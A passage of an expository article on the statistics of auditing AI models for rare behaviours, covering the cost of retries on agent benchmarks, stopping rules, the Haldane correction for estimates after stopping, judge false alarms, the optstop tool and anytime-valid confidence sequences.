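| τ²-bench | 164 | 4 | 4 | 1.24 | 1.15–1.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands agent | 500 | 1 | 4 | 1.90 | 1.79–2.02 |

For panels with several configurations, the ratio is the median across them. The OpenHands panel, which used GPT-5, shows where the extra money goes:

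| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Spend per task | Cost per completion | Cost of each additional completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $1.32 | $10.14 |

Retries cost more per completion because the tasks left to retry tend to be harder. Huang gives an example in which half the tasks succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time. The first attempt completes half of all tasks, and 90% of the failures are hard tasks. Retrying the failures once raises completion only from 50% to 59%. If each attempt costs *c*, the average cost per completion rises from 2*c* to 2.54*c*, and each additional completion costs about 5.6*c*. If every task had a 50% chance instead, a second attempt would raise completion to 75% and the cost per completion would stay at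 2*c*.

Huang proves that, with independent attempts at a constant price and a fixed *p* for each task, a higher cap never lowers the cost per completion below that of a single attempt. The two are equal only if all tasks have the same *p*. With a cap of two, the relative increase in cost per completion is the variance of *p* divided by the share of tasks completed, or 0.16/0.59 = 27% in the example. The cost of each additional completion never falls as the cap rises, so an auditor who can value each completion should raise the cap until the next one would cost more than it is worth. If a completion is worth $5, the OpenHands service should allow two attempts but not three.

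Hard tasks can also cost more per attempt. When Huang gave every attempt the same average cost, the ratio between four attempts and one fell by roughly 6% in τ²-bench and 8% in the OpenHands panel. Letting an attempt's cost depend on its verdict changed the ratio by less than 1%.

This doesn't conflict with the proof, because Huang compares a cap of four attempts with a cap of one, while the proof compares stopping at the first success with running every attempt under the same cap. Running all four OpenHands attempts on every task would cost four times $0.4152, or $1.66 per task. Stopping at the first success costs $0.93 for the same 70% completion, 44% less. So an auditor who has settled on a cap should stop at the first success, but raising the cap gets more expensive with each step.

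When the goal is to elicit a rare behaviour at least once on as many tasks as possible, the last few tasks can be very expensive. In the collection split between success rates of 5% and 0.1%, at $1.925 an audit, an additional success costs $75 on average at the first audit of each task and about $1,460 at the 101st audit of the tasks still without a success.

Huang describes the study as exploratory, and two of the panels use the same 500 software problems. The $10.14 figure also depends on few tasks, because a fourth attempt can add a completion only on a task with exactly one success among its four records, and the published figures imply about 30 such tasks. The agents succeeded far more often than a rare-behaviour audit does, so the ratios themselves don't apply to such an audit.

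### When stopping saves little

Running audits in parallel reduces the saving from stopping at the first success. With a cap of 40 audits and *p* at 2.5%, an auditor who runs a batch of 20, then a second 20 only if the first has no success, uses 32 audits on average. That saves 20% over the fixed plan, compared with 36% when audits run one at a time. An auditor who launches all 40 at once saves nothing, although that may be worth it when access to the model is brief.

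Needing several examples per task has a similar effect. If the auditor leaves a task only after its third success, a task with a 2.5% success rate takes an average of 39.2 audits out of 40, a saving of 2%. At a 30% success rate, three successes take about ten audits, so the saving is still 75%.

The fixed plan also produces more examples of the behaviour, an average of 12 from forty audits at *p* = 30%, which an auditor might use to train a monitor. Stopping at the first success produces only one, so any saving is lost if the auditor has to return for more.

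### Estimating a rate after stopping

A search that ended at audit *N* suggests a success rate of 1/*N*, but this is far too high on average. For the geometric law,

$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}.$$

At *p* = 2.5% this is 9.5%, nearly four times the true rate. Most of the excess comes from searches that happen to succeed early.

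The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published a correction in 1945 for an observer who stops at success number *r*, where *r* is at least two. If that success comes at audit *V*, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{r-1}{V-1}.$$

To check that it is right on average, multiply it by the negative binomial probability of each *V* = *n* and use the identity

$$\frac{r-1}{n-1}\binom{n-1}{r-1} = \binom{n-2}{r-2}.$$

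Each remaining term is *p* times the probability that success number *r* − 1 comes at audit *n* − 1. These probabilities add up to 1 over all *n*, so the average is exactly *p*.

If the 200 invented audits had ended because the fifth success arrived, the corrected estimate would be 4/199, or 2.0%, instead of 2.5%. There is no useful correction when audits stop at the first success, because the only estimate that is right on average is 100% if the first audit succeeds and 0% otherwise.

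Stopping at a set number of successes doesn't bias the cost per success. Reaching *r* successes costs *r* times *c*/*p* on average, so the total cost divided by *r* is correct on average, even when *r* is 1. The auditor therefore doesn't need to correct the $77 in the worked example. Dividing $1.925 by the corrected rate would give $96, and estimates made that way are too high on average.

Pooling stopped searches from tasks of different difficulty instead underestimates the average success probability, because hard tasks receive more audits and so count for more. With a cap of 40 on the half-easy, half-hard collection, dividing all successes by all audits gives about 1.6%, although the true average is 2.55%. The auditor can avoid this error by using only the first audit on each task.

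### When the judge raises a false alarm

So far a success has meant that the behaviour really occurred. Suppose instead that the judge never misses the behaviour but wrongly flags 1% of the audits without it. The chance that a flagged transcript is real is

$$\frac{p}{p+0.01(1-p)}.$$

| Success probability | Audits until the first flag | Chance that the flag is real | Flags to check per real success |
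|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 29 | 72% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 50 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 9% | 11.0 |

Stopping at the first flag looks cheaper than it is because some flags are false alarms. At a success rate of 2.5% per audit, the first flag costs $55 on average, but a real success costs $77. The proof that stopping preserves coverage also no longer holds, because a false alarm can end a search that might have succeeded later. With a cap of 40 audits, 54% of tasks would end with a real example, compared with 64% if the auditor ran all 40 and checked every flag.

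At 0.1%, most of the reported coverage would come from false flags. The judge would flag a transcript on 36% of the tasks, but the first flag would be real on only about 3% of the tasks.

If a person checks each flag before the search ends, the original result holds again. The expected spend is then $77 plus the cost of checking 1.4 transcripts when the success rate is 2.5%, and $1,925 plus the cost of checking 11 when it is 0.1%. A judge that misses a fifth of real successes also lengthens the search, from an average of 40 audits to 50 at the 2.5% rate.

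False alarms can also send an auditor to the wrong task, because the task with the most flags may be the one the judge wrongly flags most often. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) addresses this problem when choosing the best of several options. For each option, it estimates the judge's average score and adds the average gap between human and judge verdicts, estimated from a sample that people check. An auditor could correct each task's flag rate the same way, but at low rates the sample would have to include most of the flagged transcripts.

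### Stopping when an estimate is precise enough

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, an open-source tool that shortens evaluations by stopping once it has a good enough estimate of a rate. It may therefore continue long after the first success or stop before there has been one.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, which repeatedly calculates a 97% Bayesian interval for the model's performance during the evaluation, both on each item and across a whole group of items. It stops when the interval is narrower than a width the user has chosen. If that would take too long, it can stop once the interval is barely narrowing.

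Pilditch tested optstop on nine combinations of scoring type and performance level, each with about 200 items and ten repetitions. Pilditch ran every planned trial and had optstop record when it would have stopped, so the shortened results could be compared with the full ones. With a target width of five percentage points, optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials overall, and 59–84% for yes-or-no scores. The shortened scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most.

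These savings are weak evidence about rare behaviours, since the lowest success rate among the yes-or-no tests was about 5%. If a model fails every trial, its interval soon becomes narrow and close to zero, and stopping then could miss a rare success. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, which means it needs more data before stopping.

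The main test never triggered this safeguard. A separate test used artificial data with a success rate of about 1%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated a rate of 2.7%, but the rate in the full data was 0.65%. With the safeguard, it ran 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. However, Pilditch had set the safeguard to apply to estimates below 10% for that test. Under the default of 1%, an early estimate of 2.7% would probably not have triggered it.

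A width of five percentage points is also a poor target for budgeting a search. The Bayesian interval in the worked example, from 1.1% to 5.7%, is already about that narrow, yet the expected spend could still be anywhere from $34 to $175. Pilditch also reports that in one simulation, 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends that auditors who want rates first run the tool on completed evaluations, then alongside a full evaluation, and let it stop live runs only if the results agree. The tasks should come in random order, because otherwise the early ones may be unusually easy or hard.

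### Watching the results as they come in

Many auditors have no fixed rule and check the numbers now and then, stopping when they look convincing. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for these repeated checks, each of which is another chance for a lucky run to produce a false result. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) measured the problem using data from poker-playing agents, adjusted so that the true effect was zero. An evaluator who checked an ordinary interval continuously and stopped at the first favourable result would have claimed an effect in 61% of 2,000 simulated evaluations, and half of those false claims came within 59 hands.

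A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each number of audits, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The auditor can look after every audit and stop for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a version that is simple enough to work out by hand. It divides the permitted error δ among all possible looks, so that the interval after *n* audits is the observed rate plus or minus

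$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

The δₙ add up to δ however long the audits continue. For 200 audits and δ = 5%, the margin is 19 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for a rate of 2.5%. The same kind of bound gives half that margin if the results are checked only once.

A better method for rare behaviours tests each candidate value of *p* and keeps those that the data have not ruled out. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) sets out the general recipe. For *k* successes in *n* audits and a candidate *p*₀, one suitable test statistic is

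$$E_n(p_0) = \frac{\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp}{p_0^k(1-p_0)^{n-k}}.$$

The numerator is the probability of the records averaged over all values of *p*, and the denominator is their probability if *p*₀ is true. Zhou and colleagues explain such statistics in terms of betting. The auditor starts with $1 and bets against *p*₀ at fair odds, and *E*ₙ is how much money the auditor has after *n* audits. If *p*₀ is true, there is at most a 5% chance that the auditor's money ever reaches $20. The interval therefore contains every *p*₀ for which *E*ₙ has stayed below 20.

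For five successes in 200 audits, the values of *p* that pass the test at that point run from 0.28% to 8.7%. At $1.925 an audit, this range gives an expected spend between $22 and $690. The Clopper–Pearson interval was $34 to $236, so being able to stop at any time almost triples the upper limit. *CELEUS* (2026), which applies related methods to language-model evaluations, also accepts wider intervals so that they are valid at every look.

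An auditor who always stops at the first success can use a narrower, exact interval, because that rule is fixed in advance. If the first success comes at audit 40, the lower limit is the *p* for which a success within 40 audits has a 2.5% chance. The upper limit is the *p* for which 39 failures in a row have a 2.5% chance. The interval is therefore 0.06% to 9.0%, which corresponds to an expected spend of $3,042 down to $21. The all-purpose test above would give 0.003% to about 16%.

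Continuous monitoring is more useful for detecting a problem than for ruling one out. Zhou and colleagues jointly test the claim that the model performs acceptably on every sizeable group of inputs and the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a budget of *m* observations. Data can refute the first claim at any time, and in their simulations an auditor who knew where the weakness was needed as few as 15–25 observations. They prove that no valid test can usefully refute the second claim before the budget is used up, because an auditor who has found nothing might still find a failing group with the next observation.

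An auditor can therefore report an example as soon as it appears, but has to complete the planned audits before reporting that the search failed. Even then, the result depends on how well the auditor searched. In the same simulations, auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance often passed models with a real weakness because they rarely sampled the inputs that revealed it.
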